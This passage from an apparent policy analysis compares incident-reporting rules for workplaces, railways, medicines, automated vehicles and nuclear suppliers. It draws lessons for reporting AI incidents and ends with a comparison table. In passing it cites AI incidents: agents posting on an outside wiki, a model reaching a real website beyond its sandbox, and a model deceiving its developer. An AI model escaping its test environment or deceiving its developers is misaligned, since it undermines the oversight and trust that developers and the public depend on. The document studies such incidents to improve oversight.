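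Overlapping reporting duties caused problems in the nuclear industry. The NRC's inspector general found in 2011 that operators of more than a quarter of US reactors did not normally report defective parts under Part 21 unless the defect had caused an event reportable under another rule. The inspector general blamed unclear and conflicting guidance. A faulty part that an operator caught before it caused such an event could therefore go unreported, even if other plants had the same part.

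These cases involve different countries and industries, and none provides a general rate of under-reporting for contractors. They suggest that a legal duty to report works better if the regulator can check reports against another source, such as medical claims, purchase records or a second company's account.

### What could carry over to AI

NHTSA's definition of notice would prevent some of the delays in AI reporting. Under that definition, OpenAI's reporting period would have started when an employee saw its agents' messages on a German wiki, provided the law also made that kind of event reportable. The company could not have waited to decide whether the messages were a security incident.

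The order's definition of notice would be harder to apply to AI logs. Vehicle data count as notice under the order, and a message that an air bag has gone off is easy to recognise. An AI developer may store millions of transcripts without anyone knowing that one of them describes an attack. If storage counted as notice, the developer could miss a five-day deadline before anyone read the transcript. The EU's day zero is a better model for incidents that someone knows about. The deadline could run from when any employee or contractor has a few basic facts, such as which model was involved, what it apparently did, and who or what it affected. Incidents that nobody has noticed would have to be covered by a separate duty to search logs.

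The nuclear rule for suppliers suits external evaluators well. An evaluator such as Irregular may see that a model has reached a real website but not know whether the model understood what it was doing. Under a similar rule, the evaluator would have to tell the developer within a few days and leave that question to the developer. Nuclear suppliers tell their customers, but an evaluator should also have to warn the organisation under attack.

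The clinical trial rule on written transfers would help when a developer and an evaluator disagree about who is responsible. If their contract didn't say who had to check that a sandbox was closed, the duty would stay with the developer. This would give the developer a reason to make the contract complete and the evaluator a reason to read it carefully.

Railway volunteer classes could apply to unpaid people who do risky work for a developer, such as testing a model without its safeguards. An accident during that work would count as it would for a paid red-teamer, while someone who translated the developer's help pages would be in a different class. But these classes don't cover most volunteer-run deployments, because a hobbyist who downloads a model isn't working for its developer. The vehicle order is more useful for those deployments, since it requires a manufacturer to report its customers'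 crashes once it has notice of them.

The nuclear exemption for ordinary goods could also protect open-source projects. A volunteer who publishes a general-purpose programming tool would not take on a reporting duty just because an AI company chose to build a sandbox with it. The company would have to check the tool and report dangerous faults.

### Where the comparison fails

OSHA's supervision test assumes that someone directs the details of the work. A labelling vendor's worker may follow a developer's detailed instructions for rating answers while the vendor sets the worker's shifts and handles discipline, so each company could plausibly claim that the other was the supervisor. The test is even less useful for an AI agent that works alone for hours. The test also determines who records a worker's injury, but the victim of an AI incident is often someone outside both companies.

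A train accident happens in one place, but the same AI model can run in millions of places at once, and a flaw that appears in one conversation may be present in all of them. A single report can therefore matter far more than the direct harm it describes would suggest. Medicines and cars are a closer comparison because many people use the same product. But a drug's ingredients stay the same from one patient to the next, while a model's behaviour can change with its instructions, its tools and any fine-tuning, so reports about "the same model" may describe quite different systems.

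The number of reports could also be much larger for AI. NHTSA expects about 9,600 responses a year and estimates that each takes a company about two hours. If a model had 500 million users and one in 10,000 had a reportable problem each year, there would be 50,000 reports. At two hours each, they would take 100,000 hours of work, or roughly 50 full-time jobs. Drug regulators handle even more reports by looking for statistical patterns, which works because most reports name the medicine. Someone using an AI product may not know which company's model it runs on, let alone which version.

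AI incidents also lack simple physical triggers for reporting. It is easy to tell whether an air bag inflated, and NHTSA defined a crash broadly and objectively so that companies would make fewer judgement calls. Establishing whether a model deceived its developer can take weeks. AI rules could use some observable events, such as a model accessing a computer outside its test environment, but rules based on these events would miss harms that leave no clear technical trace, such as dangerous medical advice.

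Recalls also work differently for cars and AI models. A carmaker can trace a vehicle through its identification number and ask the owner to bring it in. An AI developer can change a model on its own servers within minutes, but it can't find or repair every downloaded copy. A report about a problem with a downloaded copy can still warn other users.

### The five sets of rules compared

| Rules | Who must report | Whose events count | When the reporter knows | How the rules handle duplicates |
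|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace injuries, 29 CFR 1904.31 | The employer that supervises the worker day to day, or otherwise the worker's own employer | Employees, including temporary and contract workers; not normally volunteers | When it receives information about the injury; for deaths and hospital admissions, when someone tells it or its agent | One log per injury |
| Railway accidents, 49 CFR Part 225 | The railroad | Employees, contractors, volunteers, passengers and others, with a wider range of injuries for employees | When it receives information or otherwise learns of the event | One railroad reports each casualty; all railroads directly involved report a collision, and the FRA matches the reports |
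| Medicines, US rules and ICH E2D | The approval holder or trial sponsor, with duties for some partners | Patients and trial participants, whoever supplies the information | Usually on receipt; in the EU, receipt by a contractor counts | Partners can report through the approval holder; case numbers help regulators find matches |
| Automated vehicles, Standing General Order | Manufacturers and operators that NHTSA has named | Crashes of vehicles they made, equipped or operated, including customers' cars | When it receives information from any source, even if unverified | One report, unless another company has materially different information |
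| Nuclear supply, 10 CFR Part 21 | Plant owners, operators, builders and suppliers | Defects in safety-related parts and services | When it completes the document that first identifies the problem | No second notice if the responsible officer knows the NRC has one in writing |
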